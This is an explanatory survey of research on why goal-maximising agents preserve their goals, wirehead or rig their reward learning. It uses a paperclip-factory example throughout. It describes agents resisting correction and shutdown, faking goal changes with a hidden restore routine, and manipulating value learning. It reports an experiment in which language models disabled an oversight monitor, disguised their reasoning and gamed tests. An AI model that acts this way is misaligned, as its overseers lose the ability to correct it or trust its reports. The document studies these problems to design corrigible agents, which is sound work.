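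Omohundro expects the agent to express its goal as a utility function, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles. An agent that examined its own structure could look for such weaknesses before anybody exploited them. Bostrom is more cautious about a similar argument for consistent probabilities. He points out that an agent has little to lose from some inconsistency if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and may save effort by tolerating it.

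An agent with a utility function has a reason to protect that function from change. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. This is worse for the original goal than destroying the agent would be, because the changed agent works against that goal.

Bostrom argues that preserving its goal could matter more to a software agent than surviving. The clip machine could accept the loss of its cabinet if a copy with the same file were running elsewhere, but an intact cabinet with a different file would be no use for making clips. Bostrom also thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill out tax returns, even though doing so helps them achieve most of their other aims.

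### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard gave a mathematical version of the argument. He had designed utility functions that give an agent no reason to fake its percepts, and he wanted to check that the agent wouldn't replace such a function with one that did. In his model, a policy π returns two things after each history *h*: an action *a′*, and the policy π′ that the agent will use from then on. The value of the policy is

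$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),$$

where *ha′* is the history with the new action added, and the last term averages over the percepts that might follow. The agent's own policy, π\*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Proposition 4 says that π\* always picks itself as the next policy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose π\* hands over to another policy because that policy is strictly better. Then the other policy must do strictly better than π\* after some possible next percept. At that point, the other policy picks an action and a further policy. But π\* by definition picks the best such pair available, so the other policy can't do better.

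Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

Hibbard argues that the proposition doesn't prevent an agent from improving its beliefs. The agent chooses between predictive models by checking which better explains its record, because it would have to use its old model to predict the consequences of adopting a new one. It has to evaluate a change to its utility function, however, by predicting what would follow from it. The clip machine can learn from its record that its forecasts about refits were wrong, but in Hibbard's model it can't learn from the record that clips were the wrong thing to count.

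### Three ways to score a change

Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. In their model, the agent can make any modification at any step, which overestimates what a real agent could do. If an agent with this much power wouldn't misuse it, an agent with less wouldn't either. The model covers both a program that edits its own code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, because both change the agent's later policy.

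The agent can choose either a new policy or a new utility function. It can make any change of policy by changing its utility function, because every policy is best for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes.

Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. Let $h_k$ be the history after step *k*, leaving out any modifications, and let $u_t$ be the utility function the agent has when it chooses its action at step *t*. The three agents score that action as follows:

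$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad &\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h_t)+\gamma\,u_{t+2}(h_{t+1})+\gamma^2u_{t+3}(h_{t+2})+\dots\right]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad &\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\,u_t(h_t)+\gamma\,u_t(h_{t+1})+\gamma^2u_t(h_{t+2})+\dots\right]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad &\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\,u_t(h_t)+\gamma\,u_t(h_{t+1})+\gamma^2u_t(h_{t+2})+\dots\right]
\end{aligned}$$

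The subscript "ig" marks ignorant prediction, which leaves out the effect of a modification on later choices, and "re" marks realistic prediction, which includes it. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step, while the other two agents always use their current one.

Suppose the clip machine makes 90 of a possible 150 clips a day, which gives it a utility of 0.6. It can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The switch wouldn't affect today's work. From tomorrow, though, the machine would have no reason to run the press, and would make only the 15 clips a day that come off the line when a timer tests the motor. By the old function, that is worth 0.1 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three agents score the options like this:

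| Agent | Function that scores later days | Policy it expects to follow | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever it will have | The present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Whichever it will have | 6 | 1.5 |

Keeping the goal yields 0.6 a day, for a discounted total of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent expects the new function to return 1 a day, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent counts clips and assumes it will still make 90 a day after the switch, so it values both options equally. The realistic agent expects 0.6 today and 0.1 a day from tomorrow if it switches, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

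Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that switching to the "always 1" utility function is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent in every situation. Utility is at most 1 per step, so no policy can total more than 1 ÷ (1 − γ), and this one reaches that total. After the switch, the agent has no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving utility, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case it doesn't care whether it is shut down. They do not work out which designs would lead to which result, but they warn that reinforcement learning can produce hedonistic agents.

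An ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent (Theorem 15). The ignorant clip machine therefore has no motive to make the switch or to avoid it, so it could ruin itself by accident. Hibbard's rule about strict improvement would stop it from switching in this example. As Everitt and colleagues point out, Proposition 4 therefore holds even for agents that don't understand what a modification would do to them. That protection is fragile, because the machine would switch if doing so also saved it a second's work.

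### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

Theorem 16 is about an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic value function. At every later step, whatever the agent has perceived and however it has modified itself, its current policy picks an action that is as good as the one its first policy would have picked. "As good" here means by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

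1. The first policy picks an optimal action, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy in use at step *t* also picks an optimal action. That action includes something done in the world and a choice of the next policy.
3. Suppose the next policy would choose badly after some percept that might come. The agent could have done the same thing in the world and chosen its first policy as the next one instead.
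4. The modification affects neither the percepts nor the utility of a history. The alternative would therefore have been at least as good after every percept, and strictly better after this one.
5. So the action at step *t* was not optimal after all, which contradicts step 2. The next policy must therefore also pick an optimal action, and the same argument applies at every step after that.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function, since it maximises that function. The theorem also shows that the agent can hand over to any number of successors without doing worse by that function. It covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, whereas Hibbard proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself.

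The agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with faster code that behaves the same way. Its designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty might also discourage useful changes.

The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's actions can lead to. If the clip machine will never sell its presses, it might adopt a policy that would make it act foolishly after a sale. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its percepts, as agents do with the delusion box.

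To keep its goal, a realistic agent has to predict what its modified self would do and judge the result by its present utility function. Self-knowledge helps only with the prediction. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 14 also holds for a hedonistic agent that predicts its later behaviour correctly. Such a clip machine would foresee the idle press and still score the switch at 10. They add that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still choose by the ignorant value function. A machine could therefore understand itself perfectly and still discard its goal, or have no preference about whether to keep it.

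The model also assumes that the agent already knows which actions would modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should instead give the agent a general ability to learn about such effects. An agent that had to learn about them by trial and error might lose its goal while doing so.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

Theorem 16 applies to an agent that always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to study agents with small imperfections. An agent might choose actions slightly worse than the best, or it might choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate. They found that self-modification can make the harm from imperfect choices grow exponentially, but not the harm from the other imperfections.

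The growth comes from discounting. Suppose that the agent's choice at the first step falls short of the best possible value by at most ε. A loss of δ that begins at step *t* looks smaller from the first step, where it counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent can therefore accept any later loss that looks smaller than ε today. Measured at step *t*, the expected loss can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

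where the second term is the most that any agent could lose.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10. Suppose the clip machine's choices can fall short of the best by 0.1, which is 1% of that maximum. By day 45, the limit on the loss reaches 10, so it no longer guarantees anything. The machine could install a successor today that would work perfectly for 44 days and then never make another clip, because all the output from day 45 onwards is worth less than 0.1 today. A more patient machine, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the same 1% error, would keep some guarantee until day 460. A machine that couldn't modify itself would keep using the same decision procedure, so its shortfall would stay within 0.1 as measured on each new day.

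The other imperfections can also reduce the utility an agent achieves, but the loss has a fixed limit, which is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a day can lose up to 0.2 out of 10. An agent whose beliefs about the next percept are wrong by up to one percentage point can lose up to about 1.65. Both agents still choose perfectly by their own standards, so they never hand over to a successor they consider worse.

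Whether the growing loss matters depends on why the designers added the discount factor. If they really care that much less about later clips, the total loss, as they value it at the start, is never more than ε. But they may have added the discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In that case they care about day 45 as much as day 1, and the loss is serious.

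These worst-case results show that the guarantee disappears, not that a typical agent would drift. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

### When others respond to the agent's goal

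The proof of Theorem 16 also relies on what Everitt and colleagues call modification independence, which means that neither the agent's percepts nor its utilities depend on how it has modified itself. An embedded agent can easily violate this assumption because its utility function is stored in the same world as everything else, where other agents may be able to read it and respond to it.

Suppose a supplier offers better wire on credit, but only to customers it can trust to pay. The clip machine can promise to pay, but once it has the wire, it could make more clips by keeping the money. The supplier can read the machine's file and knows this, so it doesn't deliver. If the machine added a heavy penalty for unpaid debts to its utility function, the supplier would deliver. Suppose the better wire would then raise the machine's output, as scored by the old function, from 0.6 a day to 0.8, even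 after it had paid. Changing the function scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, while keeping it scores 6, so a realistic machine would make the change.

The machine can get more clips made by changing its utility function, even though no other function should be better than the clip function for that purpose, because the change is itself an action that causes the supplier to deliver wire. Step 4 of the proof assumes that the machine would receive the same percepts whether or not it changed its function, but here it would receive wire only if it did.

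The machine has this kind of reason to change only if it cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have much less reason. The machine would do better if it could gain the supplier's trust without really changing, for example by hiding a routine that restored the old file after the delivery. The supplier would therefore want hard-to-fake evidence that the change was real. If the two expected to trade many times, the machine's wish to keep a good reputation might make editing the file unnecessary.

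Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could deter possible attackers by adding a desire for retaliation to its utility function and showing them the new function. The agent might then be willing to retaliate even at a loss, but because the threat would be credible, it might never have to. An agent could also deter blackmailers by giving itself a strong aversion to paying them.

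A series of such changes could ruin the original goal. Suppose the clip machine allies with a machine that wants rivets, and both agree to value clips and rivets equally. The clip machine agrees because it expects the alliance to produce more clips than it would make alone. Later, a stronger machine that likes rivets and hates clips threatens to attack unless both allies adopt its goal. They might agree because, under the function they now share, the extra rivets would outweigh the lost clips. The former clip machine would then be working to get rid of clips, even though it judged each change an improvement at the time. It could have guarded against this by designing its second function so that it would refuse any change that was worse by its first, but the rivet machine might then have trusted it less.

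Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- **Social signalling:** others can see the agent's goals and use them to decide how to treat it, as the wire supplier does.
- **Social preferences:** others have preferences about what the agent's goals should be, and the agent wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
- **Preferences about its own goals:** the agent's utility function refers to the goals it has.
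- **Storage costs:** part of the utility function takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely ever to affect a decision.

The two social cases violate modification independence because the agent's percepts depend on its goals. Preferences about its own goals also violate it, because the agent's utilities then depend on those goals. The model ignores how much memory and computation the agent uses, so it doesn't cover changes made to save storage. For example, if a large part of the clip machine's file dealt with copper clips and the factory would never get any copper, the machine might delete that part to make room for its production plans.

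In a footnote, Bostrom adds a case that depends on evidential decision theory. An agent might think that similar agents elsewhere will probably choose as it does. It could then adopt a goal that included their interests, because doing so would be evidence that they had adopted a goal that included its interests. Bostrom notes that the agent could get the same result by keeping its original goal and always acting as though it had adopted the new one.

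People don't seem to guard their goals as closely as these agents would. Bostrom suggests this is often because they don't know exactly what their goals are. But he also describes someone who doesn't particularly like children now, yet decides to have a child and expects to come to value it for its own sake. This need not be a counterexample to the argument, since the person may already want to become someone who cares in that way.

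### Why a realistic agent resists correction

A realistic agent's reason for keeping its goal is also a reason to stop anyone else from changing that goal. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback, since the designers may have specified the initial utility function wrongly.

Suppose the clip machine's designers notice that its utility function counts bent clips, which nobody can use, and plan to correct it tonight. The corrected machine would work more slowly and carefully, and would score only 0.5 a day under the old function. Accepting the correction scores 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, compared with 6 for avoiding it. The machine would give up as much as 0.9, or a day and a half's output, to prevent the correction. It would do so even if it knew the designers had made a mistake, because its function gives no value to what they intended.

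Everitt and colleagues expect a similar problem with exploration. Designers may want an agent to try unfamiliar actions so that it doesn't get stuck with wrong beliefs. If exploring lowers the utility a realistic agent expects, the agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one, meaning a goal that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through designated channels. Simpler methods tend to fail. If the clip machine cannot refuse a correction, it may cut the cable that carries its designers' messages. If the designers reward it for accepting corrections, it may bend clips on purpose so that there is something to correct.

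Hudson's transformation has three parts. The designers first give the agent the option of refusing any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to use more expensive methods such as cutting the cable. They then score each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, even when the agent accepts them. Finally, they add a small bonus δ for accepting:

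$$\text{score}(a,\text{accept})=Q(a,\text{refuse})+\delta,\qquad \text{score}(a,\text{refuse})=Q(a,\text{refuse})$$

Here *Q* is the discounted utility that the original goal assigns to action *a*. The new goal is myopic, meaning the agent tries to maximise only the score of its present action.

Suppose that cutting the cable would cost the clip machine half a day's output, or 0.3, and that the bonus is 0.1:

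| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse the correction | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cut the cable, with updates set to "refuse" | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Cut the cable, with updates set to "accept" | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Work and accept the correction | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The machine refuses the correction under the original goal, or cuts the cable if it can't refuse. The transformed goal leads it to work normally and accept the correction. It still plans ahead, because *Q* includes the clips it would make in future. But it no longer gains or loses if its later self drops the goal, because its score for today doesn't depend on that. It also has no reason to provoke a correction, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

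Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until somebody requests an update, the agent achieves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The proof covers original goals that place no value on which goals the agent has. The performance result also assumes, much as modification independence does, that an action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. Hudson expects that when this assumption fails, the corrigible agent will often benefit, because people will be more willing to cooperate with an agent they can correct.

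The transformed goal also gives the agent no incentive to tamper with its own goal or with the process that scores it. The designers issue the score after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so tampering comes too late to raise the score. However, the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when doing so leaves it no worse off, so the designers have to make sure that interfering with the update channel always leaves it worse off. The agent might also build a successor without a corrigible goal. Hudson's extended version penalises this, but assumes that the designers can identify every action that would create such a successor.

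Hudson tested the idea on small simulated worlds and on language models. In one simulation, an agent had to reach a target by passing tiles that could trigger a shutdown. The designers had approved one of the two shutdown channels, and the agent was supposed to leave it alone and disable the other. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while those trained with the other methods almost never did. In a second, fruit-picking simulation, giving a large reward for updates worked about as well as the transformation.

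The language models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found they intended to cheat. When the models also learned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when the prompt instead gave them the transformed version of the goal. They had also tried to disguise their reasoning in about 17% of cases, and they almost stopped doing this under the transformed goal.

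The models still tried to cheat on about 92% of the tasks, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction. The experiment used only instructions in a prompt, so it doesn't show whether training could give a model a transformed goal that lasts. Hudson warns that even a corrigible agent could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it, and that whoever controls the update channel could replace a good goal with a bad one.

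## Utility functions that depend on the agent itself

The clip machine's utility function counts clips and doesn't refer to the machine. Several of the results above, including Hudson's proof and the theorem about realistic agents, require this separation. But a designer could write a utility function that refers to the agent that uses it. Most functions like this behave normally, though some lead the agent to undo itself and a few have no consistent value.

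### Goals about the agent

Suppose the file gives the machine a utility of 1 for every day that ends with a different function in the file, and 0 for every other day, so that its goal is in effect to have a different goal. A realistic machine would replace the function on the first morning with one that was likely to last. A function that counts staples would work, since a machine that maximises staples will protect that function. There is no paradox, because the machine uses the old function to evaluate the replacement before making it.

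A goal of being less intelligent works in much the same way. The machine would use its planning ability to find a quick and permanent way to damage that ability.

Stuart Armstrong uses goals of this kind to qualify the orthogonality thesis, which he argues in *General purpose intelligence* is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be an idiot might start at any level of intelligence, but it wouldn't stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. A goal can also refer to intelligence indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot.

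His third example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A reasoner's Gödel statement is in effect the claim that the reasoner never proves that statement, so a consistent reasoner can't prove its own. The agent would therefore guarantee its own failure if it became that more intelligent version.

Armstrong therefore defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. The complexity condition rules out a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or five years to check.

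Armstrong's exclusion is wider than his examples require. "Become as intelligent as possible" also refers to the agent's intelligence, and a very intelligent agent could keep that goal forever. Even the agent that wants to be an idiot only raises a problem about how long it would combine that goal with high intelligence, whereas Armstrong's thesis, like Bostrom's, is about which agents could exist.

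*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) treats self-referential contradictions as one of four lines of argument against the idea that intelligence and final goals are independent. It finds that these arguments justify some caution but are far from conclusive.

### Whether every agent in the world is an exception

A writer on an online forum argues that Armstrong's exception is much broader than it looks, and covers every powerful agent that acts on the physical world:

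1. An agent with a goal about the physical world has to model that world.
2. A powerful agent is an important part of the world, so its model has to include the agent.
3. Such an agent contains two optimisers. A search process looks for actions that would make the world fit the goal, while a learning process adjusts the model to fit the world.
4. Each process can succeed by spoiling the other. The search process can tamper with the hardware that holds the model, so that the model shows a world full of clips. The learning process can mislead the search process into making false predictions come true.
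5. The agent will therefore break down unless its goal includes keeping its model accurate, so a powerful agent can't have just any goal.

On this view, the orthogonality thesis holds in full for an agent that plays chess or a video game, but not for one that acts on the world it is part of. The writer adds that the limit is on the values a sufficiently intelligent agent can have, not on how intelligent it can be.

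Several commenters replied that an accurate model is useful for almost any goal. A machine designed to make clips needs accurate information about wire, presses and its own cabinet, so its utility function doesn't need to include accuracy. One of them conceded that the agent must start with a fairly good model to work out that better models help.

Another objection was that the argument treats the model and the goal as two agents with conflicting aims. A learning process would have to plan to manipulate the search process, and it can correct the model after each wrong prediction without planning. The search process does plan, but if it uses the present model to evaluate tampering, it will reject it, much as an observation-utility maximiser does not tamper with its register.

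A further reply was that an agent whose goal refers to its own machinery could build a separate optimiser. If the clip machine wants to be simple, it could build a second, highly intelligent machine to keep it simple. The second machine's goal would refer to the first machine and not to itself, so nothing would stop it from becoming more intelligent. Armstrong's paper makes a similar argument about an agent that has some goal and enormous resources, and tries to design the best real-world agent for achieving that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis for that goal has to claim that the attempt must fail.

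The forum writer answered that if the second machine serves the first one's wishes, each has to refer to the other, so there is still a loop. The commenter agreed that an optimiser inside the world always involves some circularity, but didn't think this limited its intelligence.

The commenters seem right on the main point. Step 2 puts the agent in its own model, whereas Armstrong's exception is about agents that appear in their own goals. The clip function gives 100 clips the same score whether or not the model includes the cabinet, and reflective oracles show that an agent can consistently include itself in its model, at least in principle. The argument still supports only a design requirement, that the agent use its present model to judge any plan that would alter that model.

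There are also goals that a separate optimiser couldn't serve for long. If the machine's goal were for no intelligent systems to exist, an intelligent optimiser would itself count against that goal. A very intelligent machine could still have this goal while it removed all other intelligent systems, and then switch itself off.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström raise a different challenge in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They consider an artificial general intelligence that changes its partly visible utility function to get better treatment from others, as the clip machine did to get wire on credit. They argue that in highly competitive environments, such agents might end up with nearly the same utility function. This would conflict with the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, since an agent's intelligence would influence which changes it made. But the pressure to make these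 changes comes from other agents, and it applies even when an agent's goal doesn't refer to that agent.

### When a function can refer to its own value

The goals so far refer to facts about the agent, such as how intelligent it is or what its file contains. A utility function could also refer to the value it is supposed to determine. The functions below are only illustrations, but they show when this kind of loop causes trouble.

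Suppose the clip machine values the clips it makes, *c*, plus a fraction *k* of its own total value, much as someone might enjoy their life partly because it is going well. Its total value *V* then has to satisfy

$$V=c+kV,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{c}{1-k}\quad\text{if }k\neq 1.$$

With 100 clips and *k* = 0.5, the total is 200, made up of 100 for the clips and 100 for half of the total. The machine could also find this number by starting with a guess of 0 and repeatedly putting its latest guess into the right-hand side, which gives 100, 150, 175 and so on, approaching 200.

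With *k* = 0.9 the total is 1,000, the same as the score for keeping the old press with a discount factor of 0.9. They match because the old press makes 100 clips every day, so the future looks the same from tomorrow as it does from today. Today's value is therefore 100 plus 0.9 times that same value. This means an ordinary value function is already defined in terms of its own value one step later.

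For any *k* from 0 up to but not including 1, the loop doesn't change what the machine does, since more clips always mean a higher total. At *k* = 1 the equation becomes *V* = *c* + *V*, which has no solution if the machine makes any clips and holds for every number if it makes none. Above 1 there is a solution again, but it reverses the goal. With *k* = 1.5, making 100 clips gives a total of −200 and making 150 gives −300, so a machine that used these solutions would try to make fewer clips. Repeated guessing would never reach them, because the guesses for 100 clips go 100, 250, 475 and keep growing.

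The same reasoning covers more complicated rules. If changing the assumed value always changes the result by at most a fixed fraction of that change, and the fraction is below 1, exactly one value is consistent. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction.

A loop that runs through another agent can be just as harmless. Suppose one machine makes 100 clips and another makes 50, and each machine's total value is the number of clips it makes plus half of the other's total value. The only totals that fit are about 167 and 133. Two agents can therefore have goals that refer to each other without contradiction, which weakens the forum writer's reply about the second machine.

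Suppose a day is worth 1 to the machine if its expected utility for that day is below one half, and 0 otherwise. The machine knows this rule, and nothing else affects the day's value. If its expected utility were below one half, say 0.3, the machine could work out that the day would be worth 1, so its expected utility would be 1. If its expected utility were one half or more, say 0.8, the machine could work out that the day would be worth 0, so its expected utility would be 0. No expected utility is consistent with the rule, for much the same reason that no predictor can be right about a program that does the opposite of its prediction.

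Under the opposite rule, a day is worth 1 only if its expected utility is above one half. Both 0 and 1 are then consistent, so the rule doesn't determine how good the day is.

The contradiction depends on the jump at one half. If a day were worth 1 minus its expected utility, an expected utility of one half would be consistent. Any rule without jumps that maps expected utilities between 0 and 1 to values in the same range has at least one consistent value. A coin toss can repair the original rule the same way a reflective oracle repairs the diagonal argument. If the day's value depended on a fair coin toss whenever its expected utility was exactly one half, then one half would be consistent.

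Some utility functions avoid loops because the agent can calculate whatever they refer to beforehand. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents have functions of this kind. Hibbard writes the utility of the knowledge-seeking agent as

$$u(h)=-\rho(h),$$

where ρ(*h*) is the probability that the agent's prior beliefs give to the history *h*. The agent therefore gets more utility from histories it thought unlikely. Both functions refer to the agent's own beliefs, but those beliefs are about which percepts will follow given actions, and they don't depend on what the agent values. The agent can work out the probabilities first and the utilities afterwards. An embedded agent that also predicts its own actions may not be able to separate the two steps, since what it will do depends on what it values.

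### Mixtures of utility functions

An agent's utility can also depend on what the agent has learned. Suppose the clip machine's designers have told it that they want either small clips or large ones, and that the size is written on an order sheet in the office. The machine gives each size a probability of 50%. In a day, it can make either 100 small clips or 150 large ones. Reading the sheet would take a tenth of the day, leaving time for 90 small clips or 135 large ones.

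Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability after every possible history. The agent picks the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\;\sum_{U}P(U\mid h_m)\,U(h_m)\;\middle|\;h_t,a\right],$$

where $h_m$ is again the history up to the horizon, so the probabilities depend on everything the agent would have learned by then.

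If the machine makes large clips without reading the sheet, it scores 0.5 × 150 = 75. If it reads the sheet and follows it, it ends up with either 90 small clips and certainty that small clips were wanted, or 135 large clips and certainty that large clips were wanted. Those two scores average 112.5, so it reads the sheet.

A machine that scored every future with its current probabilities would get this wrong. It would give small and large clips a weight of one half each, whatever was written on the sheet. Reading and following the sheet would score only 56.25, so the machine would make large clips straight away. It would see a reason to learn what it should value only if it scored each future with the probabilities it would have after learning.

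This looks like a machine whose goal changes, but Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Dewey's mixture is itself a utility function:

$$u'(h)=\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Once the designers have chosen the candidates and the rule for their probabilities, every history has a single fixed score. On a day when the machine reads the sheet and finds an order for small clips, making 90 of them scores 90 and making 135 large clips scores 0. On a day when it doesn't read the sheet, making 100 small clips scores 50 and making 150 large ones scores 75. So the machine has always had one goal, roughly to make whatever the sheet orders. Hibbard concludes that one might as well use *u′* unless the rule for the probabilities describes some specific mechanism.

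A realistic machine will therefore welcome information that changes the probabilities according to the rule, but it will resist attempts to change the rule itself. An order sheet cannot give any weight to a function that the designers left out of the pool.

The mixture also requires a common scale, because doubling one of its functions can change the agent's decisions, although doubling an agent's only utility function never does. If the function for small clips gave two points per clip instead of one, a machine that hadn't read the order sheet would prefer small clips by 100 to 75. The machine can't work out the right scale from the order sheet.

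### Choosing what to learn

A machine that values whatever is ordered on the sheet might write the order itself. Suppose it can write "large" in the time it would take to read the real order, and the rule for the probabilities depends only on what is on the sheet. Writing "large" and making 135 large clips scores 135, more than the 112.5 it would score by reading the real order. The rule can prevent this by taking the machine's own actions into account, since the history records who wrote the order.

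Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examine when an agent can influence what it learns to value in this way. In their example, a child decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent, and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward is easier to get. Whether the child can influence the result depends on how the parents would answer:

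| How the parents would answer | What the choice of parent does | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, with either answer equally likely | Nothing, since both parents would reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | It can change the answer, but not the chance of getting either one | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | It settles the answer | Riggable |

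In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the environment determine the reward function, and the agent only finds out what those facts are. If μ stands for a possible environment and *R* for a reward function, the probability of *R* after a history *h* has the form

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions can change what it knows about the environment, but they can't change which reward function goes with which environment. The second row of the table fails this test in the cases where the parents disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right answer is the one given by whichever parent the child asks, so facts about the parents alone don't determine it.

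An unriggable process meets a weaker condition, which is that no policy changes the reward function the agent expects on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that can still exploit such a process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when the other colour wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

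Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable learning process may knowingly choose a policy that does worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the factory makes 60 small clips and 140 large ones in a full day, whichever size is ordered, and the order on the sheet is "small". If the machine spends a tenth of the day changing the order to "large", the factory makes only 54 small clips and 126 large ones, which is worse whichever kind the designers want. But the machine's score rises from 60 to 126, because the large clips now count instead of the small ones.

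Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, and that the converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also give a method based on counterfactuals for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

The difficulty is that an agent already has values while it is learning new ones. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that this makes learning values different from learning facts, since the old values can give the agent a reason to manipulate the learning process. He reports a full solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but notes that this design may be too restrictive.

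Hibbard describes a wider problem, which he calls an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. An agent may be designed to update its utility function as its model improves. If it chooses actions to maximise its present function, it may act to remove those updates. Similarly, an agent that maximises utility under a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

The conflict is hard to avoid when an agent's utility function depends on what people value. If the agent scores a future by what people would value at that time, it can raise the score by changing people to make them easier to please. Hibbard's first solution is to score the future by what people value now. But he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems went on serving people's old values as humanity changed, so the agent has to keep updating the values it uses. An agent that maximises by today's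 values may resist those updates.

His self-modelling agent, which learns values from its own record, can also learn how its utility function changes over time. It would then predict scores that already allow for the updates, so it would have no reason to block them. To avoid gaining by changing people, the agent compares how people as they were before an action and as they are after it would score the same events. If the action seems to have raised people's scores, by a test the designers choose, the agent treats it as worth nothing. This would discourage manipulation, but it could also discourage the agent from teaching people something true that led them to appreciate what they had.

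### An agent embedded in its own utility function

Demski describes a case in which an agent's choice is evidence about its own values even though the agent can't affect anything that determines them. Suppose the designers define the agent's utility function as whatever an imagined society would decide is good after a long discussion. The society includes a copy of the agent that takes part in the society's affairs. Because the copy runs the same program, it will reason as the agent does. The agent's choice is therefore evidence about what the copy would do, and so about what the society would decide.

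Some invented numbers show how this could affect a decision. The society is choosing between small and large clips and asks the copy for advice. If the copy gives candid advice, the two verdicts are equally likely. If it slants its advice towards large clips, the society will choose them 90% of the time. The staff of the real factory ask the machine the same question, and it gives the same kind of advice as its copy. Slanting the advice takes extra work, so the real factory makes 5 fewer clips. Afterwards the machine learns the society's verdict and makes either 100 small clips or 150 large ones.

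Evidential decision theory scores candid advice at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 125. It scores slanted advice at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 150 − 5 = 140, because slanting is evidence that the copy would slant its advice too, which would give the machine values that are easier to satisfy. The machine therefore slants its advice.

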